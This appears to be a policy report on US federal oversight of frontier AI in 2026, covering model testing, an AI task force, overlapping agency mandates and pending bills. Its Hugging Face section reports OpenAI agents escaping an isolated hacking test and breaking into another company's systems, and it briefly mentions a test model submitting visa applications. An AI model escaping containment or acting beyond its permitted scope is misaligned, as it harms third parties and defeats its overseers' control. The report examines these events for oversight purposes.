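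The Center has to keep a developer's secrets, but investigators can go to the developer instead. The FTC can demand the developer's copy of whatever the Center sent it, as a grand jury can in a criminal case. A promise of confidentiality between a company and one agency generally doesn't excuse the company from another agency's subpoena. October's requests for documents on safeguards may already cover the Center's reports, though this can't be confirmed without the text of the requests. In its 2024 orders on AI partnerships, the FTC asked directly for information that the companies had given other government bodies on the subject.

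A court would treat such a report differently in civil and criminal cases. In a civil case, the Federal Rules of Evidence generally allow the factual findings of an authorized government investigation unless the other side shows they are unreliable. Prosecutors cannot use those findings against a criminal defendant in the same way and would normally have to call the Center's researchers as witnesses. Results from classified tests would be hard to use in either case, because the government would first have to decide how much it could reveal.

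The Center's reports could be especially useful for proving what a company knew. If the Center told a developer in March that strangers could easily hijack its agent, and the developer advertised the agent as secure in April, the report would help prove recklessness or fraud. A good result would help the developer show that it had taken reasonable care.

Companies therefore have some reason to avoid being tested, or to choose only tests they expect to pass. Their lawyers may advise them to keep the Center's findings out of writing. The Center's work would suffer if engineers began to treat its researchers as possible witnesses against their companies. The FTC's interest in METR makes this worry more realistic, because it shows that investigators see outside evaluators as a source of evidence.

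But a developer wouldn't escape an investigation by refusing the Center's tests. The FTC can also demand the developer's internal test reports, employees' messages and incident logs, which probably contain more damaging material than anything the Center finds. A refusal could look bad in court and would annoy an administration that has already used export controls against one developer. No company is publicly known to have stopped working with the Center because of the FTC's inquiry. Companies are more likely to keep submitting models but share less about them.

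Congress has dealt with this problem in another part of NIST. When NIST investigates a building collapse, a statute bars people from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages (15 U.S.C. 281a), though the statute doesn't mention criminal charges. Aviation has broader protection. Pilots can report safety problems to a NASA-run system, and Federal Aviation Administration rules bar the agency from using those reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. No statute gives developers similar protection when they let the Center test a model, and the Commerce Department could not provide it in a memorandum, because its promises don't bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs.

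## White House coordination and the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department's promises don't bind the FTC, and the Pentagon can exclude a company whose models the Center is testing. Nobody below the president can settle such conflicts, so they usually go to the White House. Since October 2026, a task force of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force has been responsible for coordinating the federal government's work on AI.

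### How the White House steers agencies

Congress gives most powers to the heads of agencies. The secretary of commerce can restrict an export, and the FTC can demand documents. White House aides can't do either, but they can bring the agencies together and press them to agree on a position before the president has to decide. They can also influence what agencies tell the public. The budget office, OMB, reviews agencies' draft bills, testimony to Congress and major regulations. White House officials also reportedly ordered the Center to remove its May announcement.

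The president can set deadlines in an executive order. Congressional Research Service analysts list the tasks in Executive Order 14409 with a lead agency and due date for each, such as 2 July for work on the cybersecurity of national security systems. The order, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, also gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand the US Tech Force, a hiring program, for cybersecurity specialists. An agency faces no legal penalty for missing such a deadline, but its head may have to explain the delay to the president.

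The White House has more leverage through budgets and the power to dismiss officials. Agencies send their budget requests to OMB, which decides what the president will ask Congress for. In the 2027 request, the White House sought nearly three times as much for the Center while proposing to halve NIST's overall budget. The president can also dismiss most agency heads and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, FTC commissioners. These officials may be legally free to ignore an aide's wishes, but few will do so if the aide has the president's support.

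### The standing offices

Four permanent White House offices do much of this work on AI.

| Office | Legal basis | Usual role | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Science policy act of 1976 | Advises the president and coordinates research | Helped write the AI Action Plan |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Defense act for fiscal 2021 | Leads cyber strategy and reviews agencies' cyber budgets | Advises on the classified review of models |
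| National Security Council | National Security Act of 1947 | Brings departments together on defense and foreign policy | Shares work on secure data centers |
| OMB | Budget act of 1921 | Prepares the budget and clears documents | Writes rules on testing and buying AI |

The cyber director's statute leaves the authority of agency heads unchanged. The Wall Street Journal reported that the director, Sean Cairncross, told the Center to stop publishing, but such an instruction would have had legal force only if the Commerce Department adopted it. That requirement was probably no obstacle, since Lutnick had apparently invited Cairncross to help manage the Center.

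The Commerce Department is sometimes missing from White House plans. Trump addressed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his June memorandum on AI in national security, to 15 officials. They included the president's science adviser, the head of the personnel office and Cairncross, but not the secretary of commerce, whose department tests models for national security risks.

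Congress also created an office to coordinate AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST its AI duties, required OSTP's director to set up a National AI Initiative Office to support the interagency committee on AI research and serve as a contact point for agencies, companies and universities. The office opened in January 2021 under the computer scientist Lynne Parker, who left in 2022, and it has attracted little attention since. Congress has not abolished it, but it is unclear whether it still has a director or any staff.

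The office once ran the website ai.gov. In mid-October 2026, the administration's new site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, mentioned neither the office nor the Super Intelligence Force. Reviving the office wouldn't settle the current disputes, because its legal mandate is mainly research and it has no authority over tests, exports or investigations.

### The adviser's post

Until the spring of 2026, Trump's main coordinator on AI was David Sacks, a venture capitalist he had picked as his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks was a special government employee, a status that lets people keep outside jobs but limits them to 130 days of government work a year. No statute created his post, and it didn't require Senate confirmation. A January 2025 executive order made him one of three officials responsible for writing the AI Action Plan, but his influence came mostly from his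 access to Trump.

The American Institute of Physics still described Sacks as AI and crypto czar in March 2026. It reported that he and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), whose members come mostly from outside government. Sacks had left the czar's post by 21 May, when he phoned Trump about the draft order on model reviews.

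He evidently kept his access to the president, but nobody seems to have taken over his job. In June, Wiles, Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick were all involved in the decisions on Anthropic's models, but no public account identifies any of them as the person in charge of AI.

### The White House Accord

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump hosted a lunch for nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders on 29 September. That day he also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

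*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised to introduce strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, set up teams to run those controls, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz). Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

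The accord got its first known deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how it will keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet by that date to review compliance.

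This is close to how American law treats company accounts, which requires listed companies to have internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. But a public board also inspects those auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord doesn't seem to have an equivalent of either safeguard. The companies will hire their own auditors, and nobody has explained publicly what an auditor must check or whether anyone outside the company and the government will see the results. A company could also meet all the reported commitments without giving the Center a model.

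The promises could still have some legal effect. If a developer told customers it was complying with the accord but had never hired an auditor, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. The FTC has brought similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary framework for protecting Europeans' data. Words such as "will aim to" would make a case harder, because a company can aim to do something and fail.

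### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) the same evening. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives its number as 14434. The order made agencies write "super intelligence", though they don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. It also led to the Center's third name.

The order's term "super intelligence" covers the same technology as "artificial intelligence". Its definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An email spam filter could therefore count as super intelligence under the order, although researchers use the word for a hypothetical system that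 outperforms people at everything.

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times interprets the renaming as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

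Trump's order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Other laws refer to the existing definition, so if Congress narrowed it, some systems could fall outside those laws. The order itself gives no agency new power over companies.

### The task force's charter and members

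Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October. According to his post, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group's task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. No executive order or statute is known to have established it. A president can ask officials for advice without either, but neither the post nor a charter can give the group power to issue rules, demand documents or license a model.

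The White House released few details, and what is known of the charter comes from copies that The Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* summarizes their contents, drawing on a Deutsche Welle report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October.

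*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Sacks simply as part of the group. According to Hindustan Times, the charter makes him and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice external participants.

| Role | Person | Main post |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence |
| Vice chair | Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC |
| Vice chair | Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon |
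| Vice chair | Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management |
| Members | JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Scott Bessent | Vice president, head of the Pentagon, Treasury secretary |
| External participants | David Sacks, Condoleezza Rice | None in the administration's full-time staff |

The label may affect how openly the group has to work. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires many panels with outside members to hold open meetings and make their records available. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that a group of officials that includes outsiders falls under the act only if the outsiders have a vote or a veto. If Sacks and Rice have neither, the group can probably keep its meetings closed.

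The group reports to Trump and Wiles and is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026).

None of the published lists of members includes Lutnick, NIST's director or anyone from the Center. Hindustan Times names the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the FTC among the agencies the group will coordinate with, but does not mention Commerce. These lists may be incomplete. The Center may also work for the group without a seat on it, since its officials reportedly answer informally to a White House office.

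Nobody has disclosed a budget or staff for the group. For decades, Congress has used annual spending laws to bar agencies from jointly funding such bodies without specific statutory approval, so each member's agency probably supplies and pays its own staff.

The group's main product will be a report to Trump and Wiles within 120 days. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the count starts with Trump's announcement, or 12 February if it starts with the charter's adoption, as Gold reports. According to Hindustan Times, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The group will also examine risks to banks, energy, transportation, farming, emergency services and the water supply.

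Under the charter's most consequential proposal, the group may consider whether the law should require AI developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. UA.News reports that the group may also look at automated alerts. A notification requirement would need a statute, so the group can only recommend it.

### What it has done since October

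In the week of the first meeting, without waiting for the report, the leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

No general federal law requires developers to report such incidents, and the task force has no enforcement powers of its own to punish a company that stays silent. But its leaders can punish companies in their other jobs, so a company would have good reason to take the warning seriously. Ferguson's FTC sent demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October, the day before the meeting, and Michael's department had already excluded Anthropic from its contracts.

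At the meeting, members divided up the work. Stan reports that Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord, and that Michael is building a system through which developers can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton told CNBC they had agreed on "a protocol and path" for carrying out the accord.

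Michael's role gives developers a reason to hesitate to report incidents. Anthropic would have to disclose its worst mistakes to the official who publicly defends its exclusion from Pentagon contracts. Ferguson could also learn of an incident through the task force and then demand the company's records for an FTC case. Nothing published so far describes a protection for developers like the one for pilots who report safety problems.

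The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from PCAST. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". PCAST's members include Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, according to MeriTalk's *Trump names tech executives to PCAST to shape federal tech science policy*. All three companies signed the accord. The executives know the technology well, but they have an obvious interest in how the government holds their companies accountable. If Sacks still co-chairs PCAST, he will help lead work on a report for a task force he takes part in.

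On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which would work with Clayton's group. The next reported step was the 3 December meeting on the accord's deadlines, where officials and the companies also discussed cryptography. According to CNA, they repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The group is therefore already helping to present the government's technical judgments to the public, although the White House statement, as CNA reports it, doesn't name the agency that made this assessment.

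### The argument for a coordinator near the president

The events of 2026 are the best argument for such a group. The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department quarreled over who should test models, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models without interagency review, and Sacks derailed a draft order with a phone call. A chair who reports directly to Trump and Wiles could make agencies compare their evidence before they act, and developers would know whom to call about an incident.

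Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry. In an interview with The Wall Street Journal, summarized in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, he pointed to the risk models that financial companies created with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But those regulators could inspect the companies' books and punish them. The AI discussions start without comparable powers, though Clayton said the group would look at what Congress might do.

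He also argued that falling behind other countries would increase the risks from AI. That may be a good reason to avoid slow or pointless rules, but it is less helpful when the danger comes from an American model whose developer wants to release it quickly. The Center and the classified review exist to handle that case.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just publicity. Some influential Republican senators hadn't heard of the plan before the announcement, according to Politico reporting cited by UA.News. Trahan's point about durability is hard to dispute, because Trump can dissolve the group with another post and his successor won't have to keep it. But the group can still settle disputes without a statute while Trump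 supports it. Its four leaders also all hold posts that required Senate confirmation, so Congress can question them in hearings more easily than it could question an informal adviser like Sacks.

The secrecy is harder to justify because a charter that sets out who coordinates whom shouldn't need to reveal attack methods or company secrets. Developers and other agencies would also benefit from reading it. There is no known commitment to publish the 120-day report either. The 1972 act normally requires PCAST, a council full of technology executives, to hold public meetings and make its reports available, so the public may see more of its work than of the officials' deliberations.

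Choosing an intelligence chief adds to that concern. The director of national intelligence oversees agencies that work mostly in secret, while AI policy also affects consumers, workers and civil liberties, so Amos Toh's objection to treating model safety as a national security matter applies here too. Clayton took over the intelligence post only on 3 August, and his background makes this less of a worry. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and later served as US attorney for the Southern District of New York. As a former SEC chairman, he would find the accord's auditors and board committees familiar.

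Clayton may have too little time for the job. He had led the intelligence agencies for two months when Trump added AI to his duties, and his three vice chairs also run large organizations or programs. Unless the group has full-time staff that the White House hasn't mentioned, it will have to get its facts and drafts from the agencies whose disagreements it is supposed to settle.

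## Where the mandates overlap, and what that costs

Clayton's group has disagreements to settle partly because several agencies work on the same models and companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, classifies such situations by how closely the agencies' work coincides. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), GAO's guide for auditors and policymakers, defines a field as fragmented if more than one agency works in the same broad area of national need and there is room to improve the service. Agencies overlap if they have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and they duplicate each other if they do the same things or provide the same services for the same beneficiaries.

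Fragmentation and overlap aren't always faults. GAO treats them as possible warning signs of duplication, but notes that a large or complex problem may need several agencies. An audit's result also depends partly on how the auditors count. In one of the guide's examples, GAO found 209 federal programs for science and technology education at 13 agencies, while a White House committee found 252 at 11 agencies a year later.

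### Who holds which function

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 AI requirements that applied to agencies across the federal government as of July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It also describes ten groups that oversee or advise on federal AI work. Officials at OMB and OSTP, the White House budget and science offices, declined to meet the auditors, though OSTP sent written comments.

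Most of the ten groups deal with research or with agencies' own use of AI. For example, the Select Committee on AI coordinates research among departments, a separate working group coordinates it across 32 agencies, and OSTP coordinates federal research in general. The list doesn't include the Center or its TRAINS Taskforce. It predates Executive Order 14409, the Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task forces, so there are more coordinating groups now. Adding groups doesn't necessarily get more done, since by July 2025 agencies had carried out four of the 35 AI recommendations that GAO made to 19 agencies in December 2023.

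The table covers the functions that matter most for frontier models. Each cell shows whether an agency performs a function mainly under a statute, an order (any instruction from the president) or an agreement. A dash means none of these.

| Function | Center | NSA | Energy | CISA | BIS | Pentagon | FTC | Justice | White House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | agreement | order | agreement | – | – | – | – | – | – |
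| Set standards | statute | order | – | statute | – | statute | – | – | statute |
| Delay a release | – | – | – | – | statute | – | – | – | – |
| Buy on a large scale | – | – | – | – | – | statute | – | – | – |
| Receive incident reports | – | – | – | statute | agreement | – | – | statute | order (planned) |
| Investigate lawbreaking | – | – | – | – | statute | – | statute | statute | – |
| Coordinate agencies | agreement | order | – | statute | – | – | – | – | statute |

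An agency marked "Statute" can't necessarily compel a developer. NIST's standards are voluntary, and those of CISA, the Pentagon and OMB bind only federal agencies or their suppliers. The entry for BIS under incident reports refers to Anthropic's promise, in the June settlement with the Commerce Department, to report malicious activity. The table has no columns for GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, or the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse for software flaws.

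The Energy Department tests models for nuclear risks because it holds the relevant secrets. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the American nuclear arsenal, and the Atomic Energy Act restricts who may see weapons designs. The agency began testing Anthropic's models in 2024 to see whether they would help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier that distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. The Center could not have done this without Energy's experts, so the two agencies' work is complementary.

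The Energy Department may become more involved in other kinds of testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's June memorandum on national security directs Energy, the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on securing data centers and advanced AI, which can include joint testing. Transformer reports that Energy also has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, while the Center has little computing of its own.

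CISA protects the networks of civilian agencies and advises companies that run critical infrastructure. It mostly tests other people's systems for weaknesses, and now uses AI to do so. At a conference on 18 November, reported by MeriTalk (2026), the CISA official Rob Karas said his team had told an AI system to probe a web application. The system found a way to run commands on the target, and three testers with 60 years' combined experience could not work out how. Karas concluded that officials need "some kind of accountability and auditing" to understand what AI is doing. The Center's researchers study how agents behave step by step, so they would be obvious people to ask.

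### Duplications, overlaps and gaps

Only one row comes close to duplication today, because the Center and the NSA both test American models' hacking ability before release. Incident reporting could become a second case, because a developer might soon report the same breach to CISA, the FBI, the Commerce Department and the warning system that Emil Michael is building.

Most of the other shared functions overlap only partly. The FTC and the Justice Department can examine the same incident, but the FTC seeks civil orders and only the Justice Department can prosecute. The Pentagon and GSA both want to know whether a model is good enough to buy, but tools for soldiers and tax clerks need different tests.

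The gaps between the mandates are more worrying than the overlaps. No agency has clear authority to keep a model off the US market because it is dangerous. BIS could stop Anthropic's American sales only because the company couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest. Nobody has to test a model for biological or chemical risks before release, since the Center does this by agreement and the NSA's review covers only hacking. No agency is responsible for finding out why an accident with an AI model happened, whether or not anyone broke the law.

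### The Center's cyber tests and the NSA's benchmark

The Center and the NSA used to divide their testing by classification. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 assigned voluntary, unclassified testing to the Center, classified testing for cyber risks to the NSA and classified testing for nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. Lutnick's 2025 instructions kept part of this division by having the Center lead unclassified evaluations. But the agreements the Center signed in May 2026 allow testing in classified environments, and a month later Trump ordered a separate classified benchmark. The Center and the NSA can now both run classified tests on the same unreleased model for the same risk.

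The Center's staff use the results to help the developer fix weaknesses, while the NSA director uses them to decide whether the model qualifies for the 30-day review. The Center has also published some of its methods, and the NSA has not.

Suppose the Center and the NSA both test whether a model can attack a simulated corporate network. The Center's staff see it succeed in two of ten attempts and report a modest improvement over the previous version. The NSA, using better tools, gets it to succeed eight times, and the director declares the model covered. Both results may be correct, but the developer can't tell why they differ. If the NSA doesn't share its method, the Center will also underestimate the next model.

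The order leaves this to the agencies. NIST has only an advisory role in the benchmark, and the Congressional Research Service's list of the order's tasks doesn't mention NIST for that task. Transformer reported in July that the Center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards then under discussion, but there is no public indication of what that role became.

The overlap could be useful. The Federation of American Scientists article that criticized the lack of an outside check on the NSA proposed that federally funded research centers provide one. The Center already runs comparable tests and doesn't belong to the Pentagon, so it could catch a badly designed benchmark if the NSA let the Center's cleared staff see the questions.

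### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack involved several of the functions in the table, and at least part of what the government learned and did is public.

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not name an agency. It did not know who the attacker was when it made the report.

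About ten days after the intrusion of 11 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were responsible, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

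It is less certain when OpenAI told the government. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites an unnamed person who said OpenAI had been in contact with the government since learning of the breach. A company spokesperson confirmed that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the article gives no agencies or dates. On 23 July a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

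No public account cites a federal law that required any of these reports. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires CISA to make certain operators report serious incidents within 72 hours, but that duty depends on a CISA rule, which the agency had postponed to 2026. The duty also applies to organizations whose own systems are affected, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose agent breaks into another organization's systems. California has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office since January 2026, but its definition centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk and may not have covered this attack.

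No agency is known to have helped stop the attack. Hugging Face ended it, then tried to analyze the attacker's logs with American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. The June order had given CISA until 2 July, nine days before the intrusion, to issue guidance on getting defensive tools to critical infrastructure operators. Hugging Face may not count as such an operator, but it had trouble getting defensive tools, which is the problem the guidance was meant to solve.

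The powers in the table were poorly suited to this case. BIS had forced Anthropic's models off the market within about a day of Amazon's warning, but it is not known to have acted against OpenAI after an actual break-in. Export controls would have done little, since the danger came from OpenAI's own tests rather than its customers. As published by the White House, Executive Order 14409 also directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove if the agents had escaped by accident. No charges are known to have been filed.

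The FTC made the first known use of compulsory powers on 14 October, 95 days after the intrusion, when it demanded documents from OpenAI. An FTC official had said the attack made the agency's existing concerns more urgent. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary advice on incidents.

OpenAI chose its own outside investigators, asking METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyze only the part of the attack from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many of the key events happened in that week, and the resulting analysis is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own report. But the company under review still set the scope. AI developers have no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which decides for itself what to examine after a plane crash and is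 separate from the agency that regulates airlines.

### When a second tester is worth having

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that government needs some duplication. He pointed out that engineers make reliable systems out of unreliable parts by adding spares, so that the system breaks down only if a part and all its spares fail at once. He thought reformers who removed every duplicate from government would leave it vulnerable to a single error. However, a spare helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original.

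Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model has 100 security flaws and the Center misses 40 of them. If the NSA also misses 40%, but independently of the Center, it misses only 16 of those 40, so the two together miss 16%. If the NSA runs tests identical to the Center's, it misses the same 40 and the second round adds nothing. Most real cases lie in between. The chance that both miss a flaw is

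p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each tester's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same flaws. With p at 40% and ρ at 0.25, they together miss 22%.

The Center and the NSA are probably somewhere in between too. The NSA sends experts to the TRAINS Taskforce who may pass on some of the agency's blind spots, but who also know attacks that the Center's staff have never seen. Transformer reports that the British institute routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook, which gives some support to Landau.

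A second tester is also of little use to the public if it doesn't disclose what it finds. In the example with independent tests, the NSA finds 24 flaws that the Center missed. If it kept half of them secret for its own operations, the developer would be left with 28 unknown flaws instead of 16. Landau's argument doesn't mention this drawback of giving the second test to a spy agency.

Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, warned in a 2004 article on nuclear security that people may work less carefully when they know someone else is also on guard. If each tester relied on the other and missed 65% of flaws instead of 40%, together they would miss 42%, slightly more than one careful tester would miss alone. A second tester also adds false alarms. If each agency wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models, and either flag was enough to delay a launch, 19% of harmless models would launch late.

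The burden on companies is a better reason to remove the overlap than saving money, since the Center's regular budget is only $10 million. Developers may have to give two agencies access, agree on two sets of confidentiality terms and answer similar questions twice. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the classified review to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results. It also warns that concentrating such details in federal systems could attract attackers. Each additional agency that keeps a copy gives attackers another system to target.

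Overlapping mandates also make it easy to avoid blame. If the June order against Anthropic was a mistake, for example, it is hard to tell who was responsible. The Commerce Department imposed the order, the Center had apparently tested the model, and officials reportedly consulted the NSA. When Congress asked about the analysis behind the order, the head of BIS pointed to the Center.

Companies may also try to deal with whichever agency is easiest on them. In banking, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its type of charter in 2007, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. AI developers have less to gain from choosing their agency, because the Center grants no licenses and charges no such fees. But they can choose where to report incidents, and may prefer to report a breach to an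 office that only gives advice.

Government officials can also choose between testers. An official who wants to restrict a model can ask the agency most likely to find it dangerous, and one who wants to clear it can ask another. This would be harder with only one tester, but so would exposing a mistaken or politically convenient finding. There is therefore a good case for a second cyber test, as long as the two agencies design their tests separately, compare results afterwards and tell the developer what they found. There is currently no public evidence that they regularly compare results.

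### The tools for coordination

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi also argue against assigning each task to a single agency. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they write that Congress often gives several agencies power over the same problem, and that good coordination can keep the benefits of this overlap while reducing its drawbacks. The main tools they discuss are consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and management by the White House. The federal government uses all of these on AI, with uneven results.

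Consultation is strongest when the agency in charge has to take the advice seriously. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, an agency whose project may harm a protected species generally has to get a written opinion from the government's wildlife experts. Executive Order 14409 requires consultation with Commerce on the NSA benchmark, but it doesn't require a written reply to Commerce's advice. If the NSA ignores a warning from the Center's researchers about a bad test, nobody outside the government is likely to find out.

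Agreements between agencies are quicker to make and easier to change, but courts seldom enforce them and the public often can't see them. The Center's memorandum with GSA is sensible, because GSA has federal customers who need tests and the Center knows how to write them. The TRAINS Taskforce also fits this model, although the Center can't make member agencies send anyone. The most useful agreement would be between the Center and the NSA on sharing methods and reporting flaws to developers, but none is publicly known. The agencies that might receive an incident report also have no known agreement on which of them should get it first.

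Joint policymaking has gone better. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA gave developers one joint document of advice on incidents instead of three separate ones. But this was an easy case, since the advice is voluntary and no agency had to give up any power.

The White House could push the agencies into the harder agreements, and the Super Intelligence Force exists for that sort of work. But the published lists of its members include two of the NSA's superiors, intelligence chief Clayton and Pentagon head Hegseth, and nobody representing Commerce.

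## Proposals to settle who does what

Congress could guarantee the Center a part in such decisions by statute. Four proposals from 2026 would establish the Center in law, and two later bills would let the government hold back a dangerous model. None had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

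### The four texts

The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has progressed furthest. The House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, contains the revised text.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already published a much larger plan on 4 June, the 269-page discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsor the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The fourth text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat.

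| | Committee bill | Great American AI Act (draft) | Senate bill | Lieu's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence in law | Five years | Yes | Yes, with no end date | Six years |
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year | No amount in the Center's section | $10 million for fiscal 2027 |
| Compulsory power | None | Licenses auditors that the largest developers must hire | None | None |
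| Location | NIST | Commerce, outside NIST | NIST | NIST |
| Other agencies | Consults them; joins White House talks on AI | Consults them | Shares test facilities with Energy | Coordinates with them |

Each text would also rename the Center. Three would restore its 2025 name, and the committee bill would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

A statute would protect the Center, but under any of the three bills that keep it in NIST, the White House could still have removed Collin Burns as its head. Lieu's bill would make the director of NIST, or someone he designates, the head of the Center, which is roughly the arrangement under which Arvind Raman runs it now.

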